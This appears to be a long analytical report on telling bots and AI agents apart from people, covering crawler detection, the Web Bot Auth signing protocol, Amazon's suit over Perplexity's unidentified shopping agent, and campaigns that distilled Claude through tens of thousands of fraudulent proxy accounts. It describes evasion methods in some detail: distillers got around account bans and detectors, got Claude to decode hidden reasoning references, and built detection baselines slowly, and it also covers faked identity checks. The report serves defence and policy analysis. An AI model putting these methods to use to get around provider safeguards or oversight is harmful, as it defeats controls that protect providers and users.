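Timing also helps distinguish crawlers from people. A person might open an article, spend four minutes on it and follow one link, while a crawler might fetch 300 pages in alphabetical order, two seconds apart. A machine-learning model combines these clues into a score for each request, and the site owner decides which scores to allow, refuse or challenge. A challenge is a small test that runs in the browser and sometimes asks the visitor to click or solve something.

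Cloudflare reports that its system scored all of the undeclared Perplexity traffic as automated, and that none of this traffic could pass its challenges. This is limited evidence that the system catches undeclared crawlers, because Cloudflare could only score requests it had already linked to the crawler, and any that passed for human visits would be missing from the count. The company gave no estimate of how many crawlers it misses or how many people it mistakes for crawlers.

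Because bots are common, a bot detector's flags are more likely to be correct than those of a detector with the same error rates looking for rare misuse. Harrison reports that bots now generate more activity online than people do. Suppose a site gets a million visits a day, half of them automated, and uses a detector that catches 95% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people. It will flag 475,000 bots and 5,000 people, so its precision is about 99%. The same error rates gave a precision of 0.1% in the earlier example of a service with 100 harmful sessions among 10 million. The detector would still turn away 5,000 people a day, but its high precision might give the site owner little reason to improve it.

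Real visitors mistaken for bots would often be the same people each day. Someone who uses a privacy browser that hides fonts and hardware has a fingerprint with unusual gaps. A virtual private network (VPN) routes many customers through one data center address. Mobile carriers and universities often put many users behind a shared address, so one student's scraper can lower the score of everyone on campus. People who navigate by keyboard with a screen reader may produce no mouse movements, and a blind visitor can't solve a visual puzzle. Corral and colleagues recommend that customers who don't want to block traffic outright use challenges, which give real people a chance to proceed, but this helps least when a visitor's software or disability is the reason they looked suspicious.

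Operators who want to avoid detection can fix the contradictions one at a time by running a real copy of Chrome under software control, renting home broadband addresses and adding random pauses. Each step costs money and slows the crawler down, so a detector can make large-scale copying more expensive even if it can't stop a patient operator from taking a few pages.

AI agents that work inside a person's own browser are even harder to recognize. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer, so its traffic has the user's home IP address and a real machine's fingerprint, and the user is logged in to real accounts. Detection then has to rely on how the visitor moves around the site. An agent may pause at regular intervals while a server works out the next click, but so may a person comparing prices in another window. The user and the agent can also share a visit, with the user choosing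 a product and the agent checking out.

### Signing a request

An operator that wants sites to recognize its bot can spare them the guesswork by proving where its requests come from. The proposal by Meunier and Major for signed web traffic goes by the name Web Bot Auth. The operator publishes the public half of its key pair in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on its own domain, and the bot signs each request with the private half. A request from an imaginary crawler to an imaginary cooking site might look like this, with the long values shortened:

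```
GET /recipes/soup HTTP/1.1
Host: cooking.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://crawler.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1790000000; expires=1790000300;
    keyid="x7Qf"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:k9TzW2:
```

The cooking site uses the Signature-Agent line to find the directory. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, which here is the site's address ("@authority") and the directory's location. It also identifies the key and gives the times when the signature was made and when it expires, five minutes later. The last line is the signature.

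The cooking site downloads the directory from crawler.example and finds the key with the matching identifier. It reassembles the covered text from the request it received and uses the key to check that the signature matches that text. The check fails if anyone has changed the covered text or signed it with a different key. The site can store the directory, so only the first request requires a download. It can also leave all of this to a company like Cloudflare that already handles its traffic.

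Meunier and Major require a site to look up keys by directory and key together, which blocks one form of impersonation. If the site searched by key alone, an impostor could publish a key in its own directory and send a request correctly naming that directory, so that the site stored the key. It could then sign a second request with the same key while naming a famous crawler's directory. The site would find the stored key, accept the signature and record the visit under the famous crawler's name. The real crawler's operator couldn't prevent this, because the site would never have consulted the real directory.

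Two smaller weaknesses remain. The signature in the example covers the site's address but not the particular page, so anyone who captured it could reuse it for other pages on the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, and operators can also have the signature cover the page. The second weakness is that revoking a stolen private key may not take effect everywhere at once. The operator can delete the matching public key from its directory, but sites that have stored the directory will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their copies, and the protocol gives the operator no way to alert them sooner.

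### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds a key published at a particular web address. Meunier and Major state explicitly that it does not establish who operates the bot, whether the bot is harmless or whether it has permission to visit the site. A scraper could register a domain, publish a key, sign every request correctly and copy an entire site. If the site blocked that domain, the scraper's operator could register another. The protocol has no safeguard against this because it was designed for honest operators who want sites to recognize them from one visit to the next.

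A new signed identity therefore deserves about as much trust as any other unfamiliar crawler. It becomes more useful over time, because a site can attach a record of conduct to it. If crawler.example has kept to a reasonable pace for a year, there is some reason to expect it to continue, and an impostor can't use that record without stealing a key. A crawler operator with a good record also has something to lose by misbehaving. If the site identified crawlers only by user agent, anyone could exploit or ruin that record.

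Signatures would have helped with part of the dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity. If Perplexity had signed all its requests, including those sent through BrowserBase, Cloudflare could have told them apart from those of BrowserBase's other customers. But an operator that wants to avoid a block can omit the signature, just as the undeclared crawler omitted Perplexity's name.

A site also can't refuse every unsigned request, because most web requests carry no signature, including those from ordinary people's browsers. Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature, not even whether the sender is automated. The exception is when a crawler's operator has announced that it signs every request. A site can then safely refuse unsigned requests that use that crawler's name. If Google made such an announcement, sites could block the scrapers that call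 themselves Googlebot. They would still need to look at behavior to identify the crawler that calls itself Chrome.

### Adoption and approved lists

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing requests under the scheme when Cloudflare published the Perplexity test. In 2026, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, OpenAI was signing requests from its browsing agent Operator, and Google was experimenting with signatures for Google-Agent. Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud firewall and the hosting company Vercel could all check the signatures. A few very large companies therefore account for most of the known use, though the firms that check signatures serve many smaller sites.

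The standard is behind schedule. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in October 2025, and the group's specifications were due by the end of April 2026. In September 2026 the main document was still a draft, which the group had recently adopted from Meunier and Major.

A site that can verify signatures still has to decide which signers to admit, and few site owners want to research hundreds of unfamiliar domains. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that each operator publish a "card" stating who it is, what its bot is for and what request rate to expect. A signature can tie this declaration to the operator, but the site has to observe the bot's requests to tell whether it keeps to the stated purpose and rate.

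Operators could then submit their cards or directories to registries, which sites could consult instead of keeping their own lists. In the design that Meunier and Major describe, a registry lists the addresses of directories, and the operators keep the keys, so whoever runs the registry can leave a bot out but can't forge its identity.

Perplexity raised that problem in its reply to Cloudflare, warning of "a two-tiered internet" in which people's access would depend on whether infrastructure companies had approved their tools. It was objecting to Cloudflare's judgments about traffic and didn't mention Web Bot Auth, but the objection applies equally to a registry of approved signers. Cloudflare handles traffic for about 20% of websites. It also helps write the signature standard, checks signatures, keeps its own list of verified bots and sells publishers a way to charge crawlers. When it removed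 Perplexity from the list after its own investigation, it changed how a competitor for publishers' money appeared to a large part of the web. Perplexity could respond in the press, but a university archive or a two-person search engine might not even find out why sites had started refusing it.

The protocol is fairly open. An operator can publish a key without anyone's permission, a site can keep its own list, and several registries can compete. But many site owners accept whatever list their hosting or security company has chosen, as they do with lists of AI crawlers, so the default list could matter more than a site's ability to keep its own.

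Without signatures, the same infrastructure companies would still be gatekeepers, because they calculate the behavioral scores applied to unsigned bots. They keep their scoring methods secret so that scrapers can't study them, whereas an operator left out of a registry can at least see that it was left out and ask for a reason. Perplexity's complaint is stronger when it is about who maintains the default lists and whether a rejected operator can appeal, which the signature protocol doesn't determine.

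### Amazon's suit over an agent that gives no name

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, filed on November 4, 2025, raised the legal question of whether an AI agent has to identify itself at all. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a user agent that would have let Amazon identify and block it.

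Amazon argues that apps that buy things for customers should "operate openly" and accept a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon also says it has to filter out ad views by software before it charges advertisers, which is difficult if the software looks like a customer. Perplexity, quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), replied that the Assistant saves shoppers time, that their login details stay on their own devices, and that Amazon cares more about showing them ads and sponsored results.

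Unlike the site in the crawler test, Amazon already has good evidence of who the customer is, because the customer is logged in to an account with a payment card and a delivery address. But Amazon cannot reliably tell whether the customer or a piece of software is clicking. Web Bot Auth would fill that gap only if Perplexity cooperated and kept the private key on its own servers, since a key installed with every copy of Comet would soon leak. Perplexity had refused to send even a line of text identifying the Assistant. It knew that Amazon wanted the name in order to refuse the Assistant, so it had the same reason to withhold it as the operator of any crawler that a site blocks by name.

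Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal act applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization. On March 9, 2026, a district judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts during the case. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorized Perplexity, regardless of what Amazon's customers had allowed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold eight days later and threw it out on August 4.

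The appeals court's reasoning depends on how the Assistant works. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), when a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser on the user's computer makes all the requests to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. The judges held that the Assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, so Perplexity was unlikely to have broken either law.

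McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges worried ordinary shoppers might be committing crimes if sending an agent to a site against the owner's wishes counted as hacking. Courts are supposed to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor, which supported the narrower meaning of "access".

The ruling does not settle whether an agent must identify itself. The judges limited it to the meaning of "access" in these laws and to the facts before them, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. In a footnote, they wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected a further request from Amazon on September 10 and left the August ruling in place.

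Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. If Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers do more than the judges understood, it might weaken the finding that only the user accesses the store.

Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods and that anything users share goes into secure storage. People who send Muse to the store now get a popup saying that an unauthorized AI agent violates conditions they have agreed to. If Muse doesn't identify itself, Amazon must be recognizing it by its behavior, network addresses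 or some other trace. A declared identity would make the block easier and more accurate, but Amazon began without a court order and evidently didn't need Muse to identify itself.

A rule in the terms of service binds the customer, who may not know how the agent presents itself. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, asks whether Amazon could now sue users. He also expects courts to look closely at how much an agent's maker does on its users' behalf, and to hold the maker responsible once it does enough. Nobody yet knows how much is enough, but storing users' login details may make a maker more likely to be held responsible than leaving them on the user's computer.

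## Copying Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Amazon knows which customer's account a shopping agent is using, but AI companies often can't tell who is behind an account. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying the abilities of its Claude models. It said they were behind the 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) in the earlier cost example.

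### How distillation works

A company that wants its model to write better code can collect 100,000 programming tasks, have a stronger "teacher" model solve them, and train its own "student" model to produce the same solutions. The teacher's written reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student how to reach an answer. AI companies routinely use this method, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own large models, and the licenses of some open models let outsiders distill them too.

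An AI company has a commercial reason to stop competitors from distilling its model without permission, since they get the model's abilities for a fraction of what it spent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, adds the safety concern that the student model can pick up the teacher's abilities without the training that makes the teacher refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic, which supports US limits on chip exports, also argues that distillation weakens them by giving Chinese companies another way to catch up.

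The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model has learned. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) trained small models on math questions with answers from public datasets. A model that could barely do school math gained 7.5 percentage points from 1,000 examples and 15.9 from 10,000 on a test. Another, which already had the skill, gained 9.8 points from 100 examples and nothing more from 900, because it was only learning the answer format.

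### What the three companies sought

| Company | Exchanges | Targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents that use tools and computers, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agents that write code, tool use |

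DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The grading tasks served a different kind of training, in which a model tries many answers and learns from their scores. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

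Anthropic itself attributed the campaigns to these companies, though it says industry partners confirmed some of the attribution. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. In April, a White House memo accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of similar campaigns against US AI companies, and the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

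Other US companies also reported distillation in February. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Lawfare notes that Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models.

### Why the regional ban failed

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. To enforce that rule, it has to know who and where its customers are. The labs got around the rule by buying access from proxy services, so Anthropic checked the false details the services supplied instead of the labs' own. When Anthropic banned an account, the service that ran it opened a new one.

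The proxy services also spread requests across cloud platforms that offer Claude, so closing one route left others open. Fraudulent accounts most often came through Anthropic's programs for education, security research and startups, and Anthropic has since tightened verification for all three.

Cheap accounts make this approach practical. Suppose, for illustration, that each account cost $1 and each of the 16 million exchanges cost five cents. The labs would pay $24,000 for the 24,000 accounts and $800,000 for usage, so accounts would make up about 3% of the total bill. If stricter checks raised the price of an account to $50, the accounts would cost $1.2 million, or 60% of the total.

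Stricter checks would also cost honest customers. If a million of them each spent $50 worth of time and money on verification, the total would be $50 million, while the labs' costs would rise by about $1.2 million. Proxy services can avoid part of that increase by using stolen payment cards or taking over legitimate customers' accounts.

### Why single prompts and accounts looked normal

In Anthropic's example of a typical distillation prompt, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights based on real data, with complete reasoning. A business consultant might send the same prompt. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defenses against distillation, describes a distillation query as indistinguishable from a legitimate one. The Frontier Model Forum says that every method in its brief also has benign uses. For example, a math teacher might ask for worked steps, and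 a software company might have one model grade another's answers.

Individual accounts didn't necessarily look unusual either. They averaged about 670 exchanges each, or 22 a day if each account lasted a month. By comparison, a programmer's coding agent can make hundreds of requests in an afternoon. But Anthropic did not publish the distribution, and some accounts may have been far busier than average.

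Later campaigns varied widely. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It gives enough detail to estimate daily use per account for four of them, assuming that the accounts it lists sent all the requests.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
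| Zhipu, 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

A daily usage limit might catch Alibaba's accounts, which had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. It would not catch Moonshot's unless it was low enough to also stop many ordinary users.

### Looking for accounts that act together

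The campaigns left several links between accounts that a cross-account detector could find. Alibaba's software added the same prompt to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering. A more careful operator might vary the wording but keep the structure, so that hundreds of accounts send the same instructions about different datasets.

Anthropic also found that DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods, which suggested that one program was dividing the work among them. Their requests covered an unusually narrow range of subjects. One person might ask about a recipe, a tax form and a spreadsheet in the same week, so hundreds of accounts that all ask for the same kind of data analysis probably have a common purpose.

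All these clues have innocent explanations. A company may pay for forty employees' accounts with one card, a popular app may add the same instructions to every user's request, and hundreds of students may ask about the same problem before a homework deadline. A detector therefore has to find groups more unusual than those honest users form.

Khilar tested how well a detector could do this using only the text of the requests. The test data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. To each week of data, Khilar added 50 colluding accounts that each sent about as many queries as a typical user. The detector measured how each account's topics differed from those of the previous month. It then searched for a group of accounts that differed in the same way, and raised an alarm if the group stood out more than almost any group in past weeks.

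Detectors that judged one account at a time caught essentially none of these campaigns. In a final test on 17 weeks of data that Khilar had not used to design the system, the three main group detectors caught campaigns built from a public math dataset in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

Those tests were easy because colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each one. At a share of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms near the target. Fifty colluding accounts on a service with 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%. A real provider would therefore need other evidence or a better detector.

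The detectors also can't distinguish distillation from other coordinated work. When Khilar simulated a legitimate team running a standard math test from ten accounts, the detectors raised an alarm in at least 87% of weeks. An attacker can also weaken the detectors by expanding a campaign slowly during the weeks used for calibration, so that its activity becomes part of the baseline. This cut the most robust detector's catch rate from 98% to 32%.

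A second study, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), used only the times when requests arrived and answers finished, not the text. Suppose a program runs eight workers, each of which waits for an answer before sending its next request, and rotates them through 40 accounts. At most eight accounts will be busy at once, and whenever one falls idle another will soon start, a pattern that 40 unrelated people would not produce.

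Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the timing method could rank other accounts by how likely they were to belong to the same campaign. After 20 minutes of traffic, it ranked a random campaign account above a random unrelated one at least 92% of the time for several common ways of dividing work among accounts. It was less accurate for some other rotation methods. An attacker can evade the method by giving each worker its own account. A legitimate company that spreads a queue of work over several accounts also produces the same pattern as a campaign.

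Both studies suggest that finding the rest of a campaign's accounts is easier than discovering the campaign. In the study of request text, a detector given 30% of the colluding accounts recovered 96% to 100% of them, though it also needed their total number. A provider could get its starting set from accounts that share a payment card.

### Mixing in other people's traffic

Coordination is harder to detect when a proxy service mixes copying requests with its other customers' requests. If nine out of ten requests from an account come from people who want help with emails and homework, the account's topics will look broad and the timing of its requests will reflect many people's schedules.

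Khilar tested a milder version in which half of each colluding account's queries were ordinary ones. Two of the three main detectors then caught nothing in the final test. Adding ordinary queries makes each account differ less from normal but doesn't change the direction of the difference. The third detector checked only whether the accounts differed in the same direction, so it still caught the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks.

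The ordinary queries also reduced what the simulated attacker's student learned by between a quarter and a half, since they used up part of the budget without teaching it any math. A proxy service doesn't face that tradeoff, because its other customers pay for their own requests.

A distillation campaign can consist entirely of real users' requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded to Claude some of the requests that customers sent to its own model, Kimi. Moonshot showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of those answers for training. The customers had ordinary reasons for asking, so their requests might contain nothing that looked like distillation.

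Khilar gives a mathematical reason why such relays could be undetectable from the text alone. If a campaign's queries have the same statistical pattern as those of honest groups, a detector that rarely flags the honest groups will rarely flag the campaign. Khilar did not simulate a relay, and a real one might still be detectable, for example if it mixed several people's conversations in one account. But banning the accounts would also cut off customers who did not know they were using Claude.

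SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, needed fewer accounts because it bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic could have looked for the companies that collected the transcripts, but SenseTime itself sent Claude no requests to get that data.

### Working out who was responsible

A detector can show that 300 accounts work together without showing who controls them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection and attribution as separate steps and says the company attributes activity where the evidence allows.

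To identify who was responsible, Anthropic went back to evidence of identity, comparing IP addresses and request metadata (information that accompanies a request apart from its text). Anthropic says it traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the campaign with the company's public product plans.

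Metadata of this kind is better evidence than the name on an account, because the sender probably didn't intend to reveal it. A sender can still fake it, though, and Anthropic did not publish it, so outsiders can't judge how strong the match was. The timing is weaker evidence, since many AI companies were developing coding agents at the same time. MiniMax's quick move to the new Claude model is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a proxy service's ordinary customers might want the latest model too.

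Anthropic can ban an account without knowing who runs it, but it says it now tries to trace proxy traffic to an organization first so that it can act against the whole operation. When it banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even an account correctly traced to one company might carry traffic from others.

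In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. This adds weight to Anthropic's claims, but some of the advisory's dates don't fit. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September.

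### Sharing clues between companies

A single provider may see only part of a campaign. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used another US company's best model to solve hacking challenges and had Claude grade the answers. The other company could see the challenges, and Anthropic could see the grading. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests across providers and use software that switches to another route when one is blocked. The agencies recommend comparing activity across AI companies, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to several models.

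The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025. Its *FMF Information Sharing* gives examples of threat information that members might share, including suspected attackers, their methods and technical indicators. On April 6, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet said they would use the forum to share information about Chinese efforts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

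An indicator could be a payment card, a block of IP addresses or a prompt template. If Anthropic finds a card behind 200 distillation accounts, OpenAI can check whether any of its own customers use it. An IP address is riskier to act on because many innocent people may share it. If one company wrongly flags a researcher and shares the indicator, the researcher could lose access to several companies' models, so a shared indicator is a better reason to investigate an account than to ban it.

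### Making the answers less useful

A provider can also reduce what distillers gain from each answer without knowing who they are. Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing it in full. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around a related protection, in which Claude's answers contained only a coded reference to the full reasoning. They saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text.

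In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. The estimate can cover only extraction that Anthropic knows about, and transcripts bought from resellers may be especially hard to count.

*DistillGuard* tested nine distillation defenses that change or restrict a model's output, and most gave limited protection against even the simplest attacker. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) found that whether one such defense counts as effective depends on the assumed attacker. Its framework covers how many queries the attacker can make, what other data they have and how they can use the service.

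*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a defense against attackers with many accounts. A model's output is partly random, so similar questions from 50 accounts would normally get 50 independent answers. The method links this randomness across accounts. Each customer still gets answers as varied as before, but the answers collected through 50 accounts overlap more, which makes them less useful for training another model. An attacker therefore gains less by opening more accounts, and the provider doesn't have to work out which accounts belong together.

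### Speed and mistakes

Anthropic's classifiers have also become faster at finding distillation accounts. Khilar quotes the company as saying it often bans them within two hours of the start of a campaign, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At Alibaba's peak rate, an account would complete about 70 exchanges in two hours, so collecting 16 million would take roughly 225,000 accounts. Those accounts would cost $225,000 at a hypothetical price of $1 each and over $11 million at $50. Fast detection therefore works best when accounts are also expensive.

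The effect of a 0.1% false-positive rate on honest customers depends on whether the rate applies to requests or accounts. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and receives 300 million requests a day, 3 million of them from 3,500 distillation accounts. If a classifier catches every distillation request and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others, it will block about 300,000 legitimate requests a day, and 91% of its blocks will be correct. If it instead catches every distillation account and wrongly bans 0.1% of the others, it will ban about 10,000 innocent accounts, and only 26% of its bans will be correct.

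A provider may also have trouble measuring its error rate, because it rarely knows for certain which accounts are malicious. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, created artificial data with known labels. A detector of several kinds of abuse scored 0.993 out of 1 against those labels, but only 0.313 against the labels a real safety team would have had. The detector looked much worse than it was because the team's labels were less accurate than its own.

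Wrongly suspecting a legitimate customer can cost them money or go unnoticed. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic may charge a legitimate customer for a wrongly blocked request even if Claude gives no answer. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. An honest customer under suspicion might then get worse answers without knowing it, and would have no reason to complain.

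When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling access or using Claude from an unsupported country, it can also require proof of identity and ban the account if the customer doesn't provide it. This lets an honest customer keep an account that looks suspicious, as long as they have documents that Anthropic accepts.

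## Identity checks on AI accounts and the resale of access

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking some customers for identity documents, starting with developers who use its API, the channel through which their software sends requests to its models. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), organizations that passed the check could use advanced models and additional capabilities. OpenAI said it introduced the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* reports that OpenAI did not answer a question about which threats it had in mind. In April 2026, Anthropic started asking selected Claude users for a photo ID and a live selfie.

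### What the providers ask for

Both companies have since extended their checks to cover businesses as well as individuals. The table compares the current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When it may ask | Before a customer can use certain products, models or programs | When a user tries to reach certain capabilities, in routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons |
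| Check on a person | Physical government photo ID, and a selfie if requested | The same |
| Check on a business | Legal name, address, registration or tax number and official documents, if requested | Legal name, address and registration number, plus a representative's ID |
| Limit per person | One account or organization | None stated |
| After a failed check | Customer keeps existing access; staff cannot override the result | Several attempts, then a help form |
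| Storage | Not addressed | An outside company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie |

OpenAI at first let one ID verify a new organization every 90 days. It now allows only one organization per person, so a reseller who wants 100 verified organizations needs documents from 100 people, or 100 convincing forgeries.

In June 2026 Anthropic added identity checks to its privacy policy for consumer accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026) explains that software turns a user's selfie into a template of the face's geometry and compares it with the user's ID document. A spokesperson quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) said the checks applied only to a small subset of users, whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. In those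 cases, the identity check follows suspicious behavior. But Anthropic's help page lists other occasions for a check, so a request for ID doesn't necessarily mean the company suspects the user of anything.

Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the documents, but the help page doesn't specify a period. Anthropic's staff can view the records through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal. In the OpenAI forum post *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a developer objected that OpenAI can also retrieve ID records from Persona. The developer wrote that Persona deletes face scans within three years and guessed that it keeps the IDs indefinitely.

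Passing the check doesn't protect an account from a later ban. In an earlier version of its help page, Anthropic listed reasons for banning someone who had already verified their identity, including repeated policy violations and opening the account from an unsupported location.

### Transfer stations

A month after Anthropic's checks began, *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) described a large market for resold access to Claude. Chinese developers call the resellers "transfer stations", which are proxy services with servers outside China. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and don't need a foreign bank card.

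Several separate businesses supply each station. Account merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, other sellers provide foreign phone numbers and ways to pay, and programmers study Anthropic's software to see whether its detection has changed. Some of a station's customers buy access wholesale and resell it to individuals on the shopping site Taobao. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so when Anthropic shuts down one station, the merchants and customers remain. Qian writes that a replacement can be running within hours.

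Anthropic and the White House had described proxies mainly as a tool of a few AI companies trying to copy American models. Qian found a much wider group of buyers, including professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and companies that build Claude into their own products. Most of them want a better model than they can get at home, or a cheaper one.

The usual price is 1 yuan for usage that Anthropic sells for $1, or roughly 14 cents on the dollar, and some stations charge as little as 5 cents. They keep their costs down with free trial credits, other people's unused allowances, educational discounts, and flat-rate subscriptions split among several customers. Some also use accounts opened with stolen cards, though Qian could not establish how many. Others secretly substitute a cheaper model. Several Chinese developers said the real profit comes from recording customers' conversations and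 selling them as training data. Qian could not confirm how widespread this is or who the buyers are.

Qian found the stations still open and still cheap despite Anthropic's checks, even though a live face is harder to supply than a phone number. She writes that such checks can be evaded by faking the person with AI or by paying a real person, usually in a poorer country, to complete the verification. The evidence that this is happening for Claude accounts is thin. It consists of informal conversations, desk research and the precedent of Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that identifies people by their eyes. Sellers on a black market for Worldcoin identities offered iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30.

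Qian also doesn't compare prices or the supply of accounts before and after April. Anthropic was checking only some users, and she could still use Claude from mainland China through a VPN without triggering a check. The stations therefore survived about a month of selective checks. Nobody has tested how they would cope if every account had to pass a live face check.

### Accounts opened somewhere else

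Okta, which sells login and identity software, investigated mostly smaller resellers in mid-2026. It found more than half a dozen services on underground forums and messaging platforms. One had accidentally revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. Another had fewer than 1,000 users.

The first service charged 5% to 15% of the official price. It openly advertised that it did this by collecting cloud accounts that came with free credit and spending the credit on Claude. Amazon, for example, was offering new cloud customers $100 in credit, with another $100 for completing certain activities. Amazon, not Anthropic, opens these accounts, so the people behind them may never go through Anthropic's identity check. The second service attributed its low prices to credits meant for startups.

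Okta also examined signups at an AI video company that offers a free trial. It counted more than 105,000 automated attempts from 251 internet addresses, or about 420 per address. A control based on behavior should catch this easily, since hardly any household would make that many attempts. But operators can spread their attempts over rented home broadband addresses, as scrapers do.

According to Okta, Anthropic had built a system that looked for signs of account abuse in Asian time zones, and planned to remove it after developing other methods. A time zone is a poor clue by itself. Qian notes that Singapore, which keeps the same time as Beijing, led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. Some of that use probably comes from China through Singaporean servers, but the rest comes from customers Anthropic is happy to serve.

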